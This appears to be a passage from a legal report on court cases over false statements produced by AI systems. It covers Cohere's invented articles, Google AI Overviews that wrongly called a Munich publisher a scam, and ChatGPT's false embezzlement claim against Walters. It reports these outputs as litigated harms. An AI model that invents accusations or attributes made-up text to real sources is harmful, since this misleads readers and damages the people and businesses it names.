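In a smaller study that the BBC ran alone and published in February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about its news had significant problems. The equivalent share for the BBC in the larger study was 37%. Both figures come from journalists judging how AI assistants represented their own employers' work. The journalists know that work well, but they also have an interest in the result. The products have changed a great deal since 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's assistants.

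When the study came out, the EBU pressed regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis. No 2026 round seems to have followed, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement has continued.

### Trademark and false-attribution claims

Publishers rely mainly on copyright in disputes with AI companies, but copyright protects the words a newspaper wrote, so it is of little use when an AI system attributes invented text to the newspaper. American publishers have therefore turned to the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, which also prohibits misleading people about where goods or services come from.

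The most detailed ruling so far is in *Advance v. Cohere*. Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, *The Atlantic* and *The Guardian*, sued Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its Command language models to businesses. The publishers allege that when Command's web retrieval is off and a user asks for a particular article, Command often makes one up and displays it under the publication's name. *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* (McMahon, 2025), issued by a federal judge in New York on 13 November 2025, allowed the claim to proceed.

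To bring such a claim, a publisher must allege that it owns a valid trademark, that the defendant used the mark in commerce without consent, and that this use is likely to confuse consumers about who made or approved the product. Cohere did not dispute that the publishers owned their names, but argued that its customers pay for access to a model, not for any particular answer, and that each answer goes to one user. McMahon was not persuaded, because Command had shown the names in a free trial meant to attract paying customers, and because a reader who trusts an invented article has less reason to visit the real newspaper.

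Cohere also objected that the publishers had not identified anyone who had been confused. Judge McMahon did not require them to at this stage, because Cohere did not contest that the names were indistinguishable from the registered trademarks. McMahon thought confusion especially likely because publishers have announced licensing deals with other AI companies, which make it easier for readers to believe a false credit.

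One of Cohere's defences was nominative fair use, which allows a company to use someone else's trademark to refer to that owner's product, as when a garage advertises that it repairs Volvos. Cohere argued that it named a newspaper only to identify the article a user had asked for. The publishers replied that, on this logic, anyone could put Chanel's name on handbags that Chanel had not made. Judge McMahon agreed with the publishers, calling the case "a classic passing-off claim" and doubting that the defence applied, but left the final decision for later. At this stage the judge had to assume that the publishers' allegations were true, so Cohere can still contest the facts.

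In *Dow Jones v. Perplexity*, the publishers of *The Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post* accuse Perplexity, an answer engine, of copyright infringement and false designation of origin, the Lanham Act's term for misleading people about a product's source. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones & Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc* (2025), the August 2025 ruling decided only that a New York court could hear the case. The judge, Katherine Polk Failla, also refused to move it to California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can't Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025).

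In March 2026, the publishers suing Perplexity failed to obtain records of how it measures its product's performance, according to Law360's *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. In April, the court ordered Perplexity to hand over seven more months of internal user-activity logs (Moreno, 2026, *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs*). These logs could help with the false-attribution claim if they show what ordinary users saw. The examples in the Cohere complaint, by contrast, came from investigators working for the publishers in that case. The court does not seem to have ruled on Dow Jones's false-attribution claim since the April order.

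The New York Times has made similar claims against Perplexity, and Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* describes this use of trademark law as untested. One of the newspaper's claims is dilution, which means damage to a famous name and requires no proof of confusion. Only famous names qualify, so the claim suits The New York Times but not the *Limpopo Mirror*. The publishers of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the Merriam-Webster dictionaries have sued both Perplexity and OpenAI. According to the law firm Reed Smith, they object to their names appearing beside invented text and text with undisclosed omissions. The complaint about omissions resembles what happened when Apple's software dropped the word "warrant".

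Even so, Apple and Google would be harder to sue successfully than Cohere. The BBC had sent an alert about Mangione, and PCMag had published a story about drones, so both companies could argue that they identified the source correctly but garbled its contents. Apple's new label, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", would help its defence because people who see it are less likely to think that the BBC chose the words. Google's notice would help much less because it is hidden behind "See more".

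The BBC might have sued in England, where the law of passing off offers similar protection. In *Clark v Associated Newspapers* (1998), the politician Alan Clark won a case against the publisher of London's *Evening Standard*, which had run a spoof diary under his name and photograph. The court held that a substantial number of readers had taken the diary as genuine. Clark also relied on a statutory right not to be falsely named as the author of a work. That right suits an individual better than a broadcaster, and a four-word headline may be too short to count as a work. The BBC got Apple's summaries switched off without suing, after a complaint and a month of bad publicity, which was much faster than any of these lawsuits.

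### Why misled readers cannot bring these claims

If an answer engine credits *The Wall Street Journal* with a false report that a company is about to go bankrupt, and a reader sells shares in it at a loss, the newspaper can sue over the use of its name. The reader cannot, because the reader does not own the name. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court limited false-designation claims under the Lanham Act to people with a commercial interest in their reputation or sales, which excludes deceived consumers, even though the statute refers to anyone likely to suffer damage. Defamation law protects the company in the false report, not the reader. People who have sued over AI answers in Germany and the United States were complaining about what the answers said about them.

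A claim for carelessness would probably fail too. In *Jaillet v. Cashman* (1923), New York's highest court upheld the dismissal of a claim by an investor who had traded on a false report from the Dow Jones news ticker. A news service that owed a duty to everyone who might act on its reports would face unlimited liability. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten what they picked and needed liver transplants.

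There are good reasons for this rule, and newspapers depend on it. But courts developed it for publishers that made mistakes under their own names and lost readers when they made too many. A company that writes under a newspaper's name would have much the same protection, even though the newspaper would lose readers over the company's mistakes.

Misled readers are more likely to get financial relief when they have paid for the publication itself. Xataka On reports that the *Sun-Times* did not charge its subscribers for the premium edition that contained the reading list. Those subscribers seem to be the only readers in these cases who got any relief.

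## Google AI Overviews in the German courts

An AI Overview is the machine-written summary that Google shows above its search results. On 28 May 2026 a court in Munich ordered Google to stop making false statements about two publishers in these summaries, because it regarded the statements as Google's own. Four days later, in a dispute about perfume, a court in Berlin treated the same feature as a summary of other people's pages. Both are regional courts, where larger civil cases in Germany begin, and both ruled in urgent proceedings, in which judges can impose a ban before a full trial if the evidence makes the claim probable.

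### The publishers and the supposed scam

The claimants in LG München I (2026), docket number 26 O 869/26, were a Munich publishing house with twelve imprints and one of its companies. The publishing house sells its books and magazines through an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and the company publishes on technology and history under the name GeraMond. The judgment reproduces the summaries they complained about.

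On 20 January 2026 a search for "Verlagshaus24" and "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam") brought up an overview that began, in translation, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". It then listed the scam's supposed features, claiming that customers signed up for subscriptions without realising it, paid for digital issues they could not open and got no answer when they telephoned the company, and that the company kept changing its name. The overview ended with advice not to pay unjustified bills, to object by registered post and to consult a lawyer.

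People could get this answer without suspecting the publisher, because Google's autocomplete suggested "Betrugsmasche" ("scam") when they typed the shop's name. Google did not dispute this.

A search on 26 January produced a different text with much the same message. It began "Yes, there are indications of scams" and added a claim about invoices for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls that many people could not remember. It also gave Verlagshaus24 a second name, which belonged to another business whose name also ended in 24. Both overviews cited an article in which a law firm warned about other companies, but the article did not mention the publishers. The software seems to have merged the businesses, probably because their names were similar, though the court did not investigate how it happened.

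The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February and sent a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced an overview similar in its main points. On 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment the text had changed, and new overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business that appeared in similar contexts.

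The court forbade Google to make or spread eight sets of statements about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary. These included claims that the publishers ran scams, lured customers into subscription traps and had links with the other companies. For each breach, the court can fine Google up to €250,000 or order the detention of its managers for up to six months. Google must also pay 80% of the court costs and of the publishers' legal fees. The publishers did not ask for damages, which German law normally grants only against someone who was at fault.

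The court refused two of the publishers' requests. The first concerned the claim that they worked with a certain debt collection firm. The publishers had not shown that this was untrue, and the court thought the claim too harmless to make Google prove it. The second was for a ban on the statement that they sold subscriptions by dubious means and collected debts, which the court said appeared in neither overview. But the last sentence of the 20 January overview, as the judgment reproduces it, warns of a known ploy that involves both practices. The judges may have overlooked this sentence or thought that it described the ploy and not the publishers.

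### Direct and indirect liability

In German law, anyone whose rights are being unlawfully violated can demand that the person responsible, the *Störer* ("interferer"), stop, without having to prove fault. A direct interferer causes the harm by its own conduct, while an indirect interferer knowingly contributes to harm that somebody else causes. For example, someone who paints a libel on a wall is a direct interferer, and the wall's owner may be an indirect one if they could remove it but leave it there.

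Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German courts have long treated search engines as indirect interferers, which have to act only after receiving a specific notice of a violation that anyone could recognise at first sight. A search engine becomes a direct interferer if it makes the content its own, meaning that a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, would think the company had visibly taken responsibility for it. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has told the lower courts to be cautious about finding this.

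Google built its defence on this distinction. It argued that it merely displayed other people's information automatically, and that neither the letter nor the form had revealed an obvious violation, because it could not know whether the publishers had ties to the other companies. It also argued that the overviews had some basis, citing customer complaints on review sites and in forums about unfair reminders, subscriptions they had paid for but not received, and unfriendly service. It added that the text no longer appeared.

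The court rejected the last point quickly. Google's software writes a new overview for each search, and even by Google's own account, nobody could be sure that the false statements would not return. Only a signed promise, with a penalty for breaking it, would have removed the risk, and Google had not given one. Courts have applied this rule to newspapers, but it is stricter for Google because, unlike a newspaper that knows whether it plans to print a sentence again, Google cannot know what its software will write. It therefore has to prevent the sentence from reappearing or risk the fine.

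### Why the court saw Google's own statement

The court first considered the structure of the overviews, which answered the question with "Yes" and then gave a summary, a list of features and a set of recommendations. None of the linked pages had this structure. The court attributed the result to Google because Google had introduced the software, offered it to users and was the only party that could influence its algorithms.

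The court gave more weight to the content. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies or claimed that they often changed their names. The judges added that an ordinary list of search results would probably not have included the law firm's article, let alone as the leading source, because the article had nothing to do with the publishers.

The argument from content is much stronger than the argument from form. Any competent summary uses its own words and order, so if form were enough, even a faithful summary would be its author's own statement. The two arguments lead to the same result when the software has invented a claim, but to different results when it has repeated one that someone else made.

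The Munich injunction also covers some claims of that kind. The complaints about unanswered telephones and locked digital issues may well have come from customer reviews. The court held that Google had adopted them because it had put them into words that the reviews did not contain. The court then applied a principle from criminal defamation law that whoever spreads a damaging factual claim must show that it is true. Reviews by unknown users were not enough, and Google had not shown that it or its software had checked them.

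Freedom of expression did not protect Google either. German law protects opinions more strongly than false statements of fact, and the court classified the sentence about dubious business practices as an opinion. But the court gave it little weight, partly because it rested on false facts and partly because an algorithm had produced it and it expressed nobody's conviction. In the court's view, Google was mainly conducting business and only secondarily taking part in public debate. The same reasoning would apply to a company whose chatbot comments on politics.

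### Earlier rulings on search results and autocomplete

Google could cite two judgments of the Federal Court of Justice in its favour. In 2018 the court declined to require search engines to check pages before listing them. It reasoned that nobody could use the internet without search engines, and that a general duty to check would threaten their existence. A search engine usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists, so it cannot investigate whether the content is lawful.

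In the other judgment, from 2013, the Federal Court of Justice held Google responsible in principle for its autocomplete suggestions, because Google's own program combines the words. However, Google had to act only once it knew of a possible violation.

The Munich court found that neither judgment applied to overviews. An autocomplete suggestion proposes a question, whereas an overview gives an answer. Unlike search results, overviews are not indispensable, because a list of links already makes the mass of data manageable. Google cannot easily check what a stranger has written on a website, but it can compare an overview with its source pages.

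Vetrugno thinks the judgment's strongest point is the one about indispensability, but the point about checking seems more persuasive. Many useful services are dispensable, and usefulness alone is a poor guide to who should be liable for mistakes. But the 2018 judgment largely rested on the difficulty of checking, which mostly disappears when the company only has to compare two texts it already has.

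The judges left open the possibility that Google has to check an overview only after somebody has pointed out a possible violation. They did not have to decide this, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's own form, and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. But they refused to limit the duty further to obvious violations. So the judgment does not clearly establish that Google must check every overview in advance, even though the judges called Google a direct interferer.

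### Links and labels

Google argued that users can see the links, understand that the summary is based on other people's pages, and know not to trust AI-generated text blindly. The summary also carried the heading "AI Overview", and a three-dot menu offered further explanations.

The court accepted that users could check the links, but held that a company remains liable for a false statement even if the reader could have found the truth by researching further. German courts have long protected the "front-page reader", who sees a headline at a newsstand and does not buy the paper. If the headline makes a complete statement by itself, the publisher cannot rely on a correction on page five. The same applies to short teasers on websites and in apps. An overview is also complete in itself, and the Munich overviews contained no indication that they might be unreliable.

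The judges added that Google's argument undermined its own product, because an overview would save users little time if they had to check it against every link. Apple's labelled notification summaries have the same weakness.

This part of the judgment might have come out differently if the overview had carried a prominent warning like Apple's, which would have given readers a reason to check. It would not have changed the court's main finding, because an invented connection is not someone else's statement, even with a warning attached.

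### The gap in protection

Paragraph 46 of the judgment explains why the court refused to limit Google's duty to obvious violations. If the old rule for search results applied to overviews, the publishers could turn to the overview's sources, but the false statement existed only in the overview itself. The law firm whose article Google cited had written about other companies, and none of the customers who wrote the reviews had connected the publishers with those companies.

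The publishers would therefore have to turn to Google, which would reply, as it did in this case, that it could not tell whether they had ties to the other companies. A hidden business relationship is not visible at first sight, so the violation would not be obvious, and neither Google nor anyone else would have to stop the injury to the publishers.

This is almost exactly what "accountability gap" means in this field, and the court closed the gap by holding the company that wrote the sentence responsible for it. The gap is also the best argument in the judgment, but the argument works only where the overview goes beyond its sources. If a named newspaper had made the same accusation and the overview had repeated it faithfully, the publishers could have sued the newspaper, and there would be no gap of this kind. Anonymous reviews fall in between, because their authors exist but the victim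 may never find them.

Asking complainants for more evidence could also help close the gap, but it would burden people who may have only just learned of the overview, and Google would still decide whether the evidence was good enough. The publishers gave the court a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other companies. If they had attached it to their first letter, Google would have found it harder to call the matter unclear.

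### Generated text and the DSA

The Munich court held that Google could not use the hosting exemption in the Digital Services Act (DSA) because Google had created the statement, not just hosted it. This agrees with recital 18 of the act.

The court also noted that Article 6(4) of the DSA allows national courts to order even an exempt provider to end or prevent a violation. The DSA would therefore not rule out an injunction even if a higher court decided that overviews were hosted material. But the classification would matter for damages and for the German rule that an indirect interferer has to act only on obvious violations.

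Treating generated text as the company's own may disadvantage victims without lawyers. If an overview is not hosted content, a host's duty under Article 16 to accept and handle notices may not apply to it. The person named in the overview would then have a stronger claim in court but a weaker right to a complaint form. Google offers a form anyway, but it did little to help the publishers.

The publishers could not use data protection law, because the General Data Protection Regulation protects only natural persons. The judges found that the EU's AI Act, so far as it already applied, gave the publishers only the right to complain to a supervisory authority.

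### The perfume case in Berlin

In LG Berlin II (52 O 62/26, 1 June 2026), a company in a perfume and cosmetics group sued over Google's answers to queries such as "name me fragrance twins", meaning cheap perfumes that imitate famous ones. Both the AI Overview and AI Mode, a section of Google's search where users can ask follow-up questions, listed the imitations and linked to their sellers. The company argued that this infringed its trademarks and was unfair competition.

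A trademark owner can stop others from *using* the mark in business. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a company uses a mark only if it controls the use and the mark is part of its own commercial communication. In 2010, it held that Google did not use a trademark merely by letting advertisers book it as a search keyword. In 2022, in a case about Louboutin shoes on Amazon, it held that a marketplace may itself be using a mark if its presentation makes shoppers think that the marketplace is selling the goods.

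The Berlin court concluded that Google had only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content. It held that a normally informed user sees the overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write content of its own. The court also found that Google did not control the answer, because its content depended on what third parties had published. Advertisements for imitations sometimes appeared above the overview, but this made no difference because the sellers had not paid for the links inside the text. The unfair competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume company do not compete.

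| | Munich | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Legal question | Must Google stop false statements that damage a business? | Did Google use the trademarks in its own commercial communication? |
| Origin of the disputed text | A connection that no linked page made | Comparisons that the sellers' own pages made |
| How an average user sees the overview | As a complete answer | As a summary of search results |
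| Who determines the content | Google, through its algorithms | The websites, through what they publish |
| Failure to act after a complaint | Established | Expressly not argued |
| Result | Injunction, with two requests refused | Application refused |

The judgments differ mostly because the cases raised different legal questions. A journalist who repeats a trademark in an article about perfume is not using it in the legal sense, but can still be liable for a false accusation in the same article. The perfume imitations also existed, and their sellers did compare them with the originals. The perfume company could sue those sellers, while the Munich publishers had no comparable third party to sue.

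The Berlin applicant wanted the brand names removed from the answers whatever their source. It also told the court that its case was not about whether Google had wrongly failed to act after learning of other people's infringements. The court therefore did not consider the kind of complaint the Munich publishers had made, although the applicant had sent Google a warning letter.

According to the German law firm SKW Schwarz, both judgments apply the principle that a company loses the privileges of a search engine when it makes an AI output its own statement. That is a fair description of the law, but the courts disagree about how the same kind of user understands the same feature. The Munich court found that the user sees a finished answer from Google, while the Berlin court found that the user sees only a digest of links. The Berlin judges thought this would be true even if the text did not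 refer to its sources. If they are right, Google has a good argument that it did not adopt the customer reviews in the Munich case either.

The Berlin court's view of control is harder to defend. It said that Google did not influence which sources its software used for an answer. This may be true in a narrow sense, as the applicant had not shown that Google favoured its advertisers. But Google decides how its software ranks pages, and it removes whole sites under its spam policies, as the section on content farms described. These decisions very likely affect which sources an overview uses.

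### Rulings in other German courts

On 24 September 2026 the regional court in Aachen followed the Munich court in a case about a doctor (8 O 268/26). *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) gives a lawyer's account of the order. The doctor had been a professor and head physician at a university hospital until the end of June. On 28 August a colleague pointed out that searching for the doctor's name and the word "Freistellung" (release from duties) produced a detailed answer in AI Mode. The answer attributed to the doctor a release from duties, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits that actually involved another former professor.

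The doctor complained the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's warning letter on 15 September did not help either. The court banned three versions of the text less than four weeks after the colleague's message. It said that Google could easily have checked the statements by entering the doctor's objections into its own AI, which would have answered that the statements were false.

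That remark is awkward for Google because it can no longer use scale as an excuse. Google doubtless receives more complaints than people could investigate individually, but its software could compare the complaint, the answer and the sources in seconds. The result would not always be right, and a model that confused two professors once may do so again, but the court was convinced that it would not have repeated the mistake in this case.

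Products from other companies are also affected. In September 2025 the Hamburg regional court applied personality rights law to a false statement by Grok, the chatbot on X. In the same month, the Frankfurt regional court considered AI Overviews under competition law and, according to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, found that false AI texts could obstruct competition under certain conditions. The concern is that users who read the answer on Google's page no longer visit other sites. Competition law can therefore help businesses that depend on search traffic, but not private individuals.

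The higher regional court in Hamm heard a case about a company's chatbot rather than a search engine. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the beauty treatment company Aesthetify, whose chatbot had told a customer that its two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They were doctors but had never completed specialist training. When asked which specialist title they held, the chatbot gave one that does not exist. The company said it had trained the chatbot only on its own website texts and frequently asked questions, and both sides agreed that the website had never made the claim.

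Aesthetify argued that the software worked autonomously and that nobody could reconstruct why it had given these answers. In May 2026 the court held that the answers were the company's own commercial conduct. The company had chosen to use the chatbot and could set limits for it, and did so when it stopped the false answers after the association's complaint. The reasoning resembles the Munich argument about control, but it is easier to accept here because visitors to a clinic's website expect the clinic to describe its own doctors.

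Vetrugno describes these rulings, apart from Aachen, which came later, as a convergence. He overstates their agreement because he leaves out Berlin. The courts that dealt with false statements of fact have mostly held Google responsible, while the one that dealt with the repetition of real advertising did not. It is not yet clear whether the courts would hold Google responsible for an accurate summary of a false accusation.

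### Google's appeal

Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable When* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would challenge the Munich judgment. No appeal ruling appears to have been published by December 2026. *Germany*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital regulation, lists the injunction as in force. The injunction also applies outside Germany, because the Munich judges refused Google's request to limit it to German territory and noted that other EU countries must recognise it.

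An appeal in the Munich case would go to the city's higher regional court and end there, because German procedure does not allow injunction cases to go on to the Federal Court of Justice. One of the parties would have to bring ordinary proceedings to get a ruling from the highest court. The Hamm case may reach that court sooner, because it was not an urgent application and the Hamm court expressly allowed an appeal. But a ruling about a clinic's chatbot would not necessarily settle how the law treats a search engine that summarises other people's pages.

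### Whether answer engines would stop naming people and firms

At the hearing in Munich, Google argued that liability for overviews would make AI in search impossible, but the court noted that Google had offered no evidence for this. A more modest version of the argument is worth taking seriously. If every sentence about a person or company can lead to an injunction, the safest choice for a provider is to leave people and companies out of its answers, and readers would lose true information along with the false.

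Aesthetify's fix shows how this might happen. The company told its chatbot to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word "Facharzt" (medical specialist) and added a filter that blocked the word in answers. But it had advertised other doctors on its website, some of them former employees, who really were specialists. The filter stops the chatbot from inventing a specialist and presumably also from identifying a real one. This does little harm to a small clinic, but a search engine that filtered the name of everyone who complained would soon be unable to answer even simple questions about many people.

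In the publishers' case, by contrast, Google's later overview still covered the publisher and warned readers not to confuse it with the dubious business. This was more useful than either the original overview or saying nothing about the publisher. Google attributed the change to revision through machine learning, and the judgment does not record whether anyone at the company intervened. One improved overview proves little about how Google treats complaints in general, but it shows that an answer engine can correct a mistake without removing the affected company's name.

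A sensible check would also be narrower than the objection implies. It could apply only when an answer accuses an identifiable person or company of a crime, fraud or something similarly damaging. The software would then have to find a linked page that makes the same accusation about the same party. The Munich overviews would have failed this check because the law firm's article did not mention the publishers. Confusion between two professors with similar careers is harder to catch, because the linked page does contain the accusation and the software would have to detect that it concerns someone else. The check would take computing time, and no public figures show how many overviews it would affect.

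True accusations are the more difficult problem. Consumers who ask whether a company is a scam most need the answer when it is one, but such a company can also send Google a letter demanding removal. Under the Munich judgment, Google could not reply that the violation was not obvious, and in court it would have to show that the accusation was true. Complaints from unknown customers would not be enough, although they are often the first sign of fraud. Investigating each letter costs far more than deleting a paragraph, and Google's handling of the bogus copyright claims against *Press Gazette* suggests that it would choose deletion when doubtful notices arrive in bulk.

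The damage would be smaller than it sounds, because the Munich judgment does not change the lenient rule for ordinary search results. A user could still find the law firm's warning and the customers' reviews and read them in their original wording. The sentence that begins with "Yes" might disappear. For most questions about companies this would be a tolerable loss, and it would have prevented the publishers' case. But some people who read only the top of the page would miss a warning they needed.

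## AI-generated defamation in the American courts

Unlike the Munich publishers, Americans who sue over a false AI answer usually want damages, but two rules can prevent them from winning. Section 230 protects an online service if the false information came from someone else. Where it does not apply, the claimant must still prove fault, which means negligence for most private people and "actual malice", a much stricter standard, for public figures. Feiner reported in *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* that, as of late 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. The three lawsuits against Google described below do not appear to have changed that.

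### Section 230 and altered content

A service can change what it shows and keep its immunity unless it makes a "material contribution" to whatever makes the content unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a website that matched people looking for roommates. The site required users to choose from menus of answers about their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped to create the allegedly discriminatory content, but that it remained immune for whatever users typed into a blank comment box.

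The judges gave an example that fits AI summaries well. An editor who shortens a user's message or corrects its spelling is immune, but loses immunity by deleting "not" from a message saying that somebody "did not steal the artwork," because the deletion creates the libel.

Search engines have done well under this test, even when their software produced a misleading result. When Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name, one Google result showed the words "indecency with a child", an ellipsis, and then the title of a lawsuit he had once brought. The phrase came from an unrelated case next to his on the page Google had indexed. O'Kroley sued for $19.2 trillion. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held Google immune because its software had only trimmed and reformatted someone else's text, even though Google had left the result up after he complained. Courts still protect search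 engines in this way. Law professor Eric Goldman's blog post *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) includes a 2025 ruling against a convicted man who blamed Google for returning illegal images he had not searched for.

In O'Kroley's case, Google's search result put two fragments side by side and left the reader to connect them. An AI Overview makes the connection in a sentence written by its software, as the one in Munich did. In *Defamation by chatbot*, Baughman (2026), a lawyer for one of the people suing Google, argues that companies call this software generative because it produces new text, and that a chatbot that only copied web pages would be no more useful than a search engine.

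In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), a federal judge in California accepted a similar argument about advertising, allowing claims over unlawful advertisements to proceed on the theory that Meta's generative AI tools could make the company the advertisements' "creator". The judge considered this allegation stronger than one in an earlier case, which claimed only that Meta's software had optimised how an advertisement looked. The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the judge had to assume the allegations were true and that other courts need not follow the decision.

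### The argument that a summary is other people's information

Google could answer that an overview only condenses what other people have published. Two appeals court decisions support this argument. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), a locksmith argued that Yelp had created its own content by turning customers' reviews into a star rating. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the rating only reduced the customers' scores to a single figure. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), honest locksmiths complained that Google Maps showed dishonest competitors at places where those competitors had no premises. Google's software had converted the competitors' details, some of them vague, into exact points on a map, but the D.C. Circuit still treated the points as the competitors' information.

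An overview also condenses what others supplied. If a star rating is still the customers' information, a faithful summary of their reviews arguably is too. The statute's reference to tools that "digest" content supports this view.

But the comparison fails when the software adds a fact. Anyone can calculate Yelp's rating from the customers' scores, but no calculation could derive a nonexistent lawsuit from the four pages Google cited about the company Wolf River Electric. A defendant can say that the model "remixed" its training data, but Baughman, borrowing from the law professor Eugene Volokh, replies that people also make sentences out of words and patterns they have met before, and the law still holds them responsible for the result.

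Lawyers increasingly expect AI companies to lose the argument that Section 230 protects them. In a post reproduced in Spill's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, Volokh wrote that Google could be liable for its AI's output where it would not be for ordinary search results. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) summarises the two lawyers' argument that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least early in a case. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text composed by AI goes beyond choosing or digesting content and so falls outside the protection. His remarks are not binding, but Baughman wrote in February 2026 that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI.

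### The same accusation copied, paraphrased and invented

The material contribution test gives different results for sentences that look almost identical to a reader. Suppose that Marta Lind, the baker in the earlier example about writing software, finds a search engine displaying the false claim that inspectors closed her bakery because of rats. Her chances in court depend on what the source page contained.

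| Source page | Search engine's text | Likely result under Section 230 | Whom Lind can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blogger's false sentence, "Inspectors closed Lind's bakery after finding rats" | The same sentence, word for word | Immune, even after Lind complains | The blogger |
| The same false sentence | "Lind's bakery had to shut because of a rat infestation" | Probably immune, because the software changed the words and not the accusation | The blogger, and possibly the search company |
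| "Inspectors did not close Lind's bakery, despite rumours about rats" | "Inspectors closed Lind's bakery over rats" | Probably not immune, because the software created the accusation | The search company |
| A true report that inspectors closed the restaurant next door | "Inspectors closed Lind's bakery after finding rats" | Probably not immune, because nobody else provided the information | The search company |

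The paraphrase is the least certain case. A judge who read the statute's words "in part" literally could find that a company helped to create a sentence if its model chose every word. The material contribution test favors the company and seems the better guide, since Lind's injury comes from the accusation, not the phrasing. The result is still uncomfortable, because a search company would be protected if it repeated an anonymous blogger's lie in its own confident prose without checking it. The Munich court held Google responsible for much the same thing when its overview adopted complaints that may have come from customer reviews.

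Lind also has to show which of these things happened. Google displays links beside its overviews, so she can read the pages and see that none of them mentions her. A chatbot may answer from its training data without citing any source. Baughman writes that the "remix" defence should fail if the claimant proves that the false information did not exist before the chatbot produced it, but Lind cannot search the whole internet. It would be fairer to make the company name the page, because the company claims that somebody else provided the information.

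### What the courts have decided

None of the main American cases has produced a ruling on Section 230, so the decisions concern the ordinary requirements of defamation law.

| Case | Stage | Section 230 | Disclaimers | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | OpenAI won in May 2025, after the parties had exchanged evidence | Not a ground for the decision | Counted strongly in OpenAI's favour | Neither negligence nor actual malice proved |
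| Wolf River Electric v. Google (Minnesota) | Back in state court since January 2026 | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided; probably negligence for actual losses |
| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | Google's motion to dismiss denied in July 2026 | Not mentioned in the ruling | Left until there is evidence | Actual malice, adequately alleged |
| Keene v. Google (Illinois) | Part of the claim allowed in September 2026 | No reported decision | A disputed question of fact | Actual malice |

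Google's lawyers may be saving the Section 230 argument for later, or may not want to provoke the first appeal ruling against it.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters is a radio host who comments on gun rights. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, and it answered that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the group's money. Walters was not a party to the suit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. He sued OpenAI in Georgia.

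*Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) sets out the three separate grounds on which Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and the answer contained contradictions and other signs of unreliability. Riehl did not believe it either, and within 90 minutes he had established that it was false.

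Walters also failed to prove fault. His lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, the ABA Journal reported. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) adds that she regarded the lawyer's theory as a form of strict liability, or liability without fault, which Georgia's defamation law does not impose. As a prominent commentator on the subject, Walters was also a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice. He could not recover damages because he admitted that the answer had not harmed him.

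Cason's reasoning on negligence depends heavily on Walters's failure to offer expert evidence of what OpenAI should have done. OpenAI's own expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, but that would be weak evidence if the whole industry were careless. In the negligence case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held a tugboat owner responsible for not equipping its tugs with working radios, although most tugs had none. A claimant who could name a simple check that OpenAI had left out would be in a much better position than Walters.

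The ruling on disclaimers is also narrower than it may seem. A newspaper that printed "we sometimes make mistakes" on every page would still be liable for a false report of embezzlement. Riehl had much more than a general warning to make him suspicious, and he could check the answer against the real lawsuit. Lambert notes that the case does not settle what happens when many people read a false answer and believe it, when the victim has told the company about it, or when the victim can show real losses. Each of the three cases against Google raises at least one of these questions.

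### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric is a solar panel company with about 200 employees in Minnesota. On or around 2 September 2024, its staff discovered that a Google search for the company and the word "lawsuit" brought up an AI Overview with the claim that the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General". The overview also listed allegations of hidden fees, high-pressure selling and exaggerated savings, but the attorney general had never sued the company.

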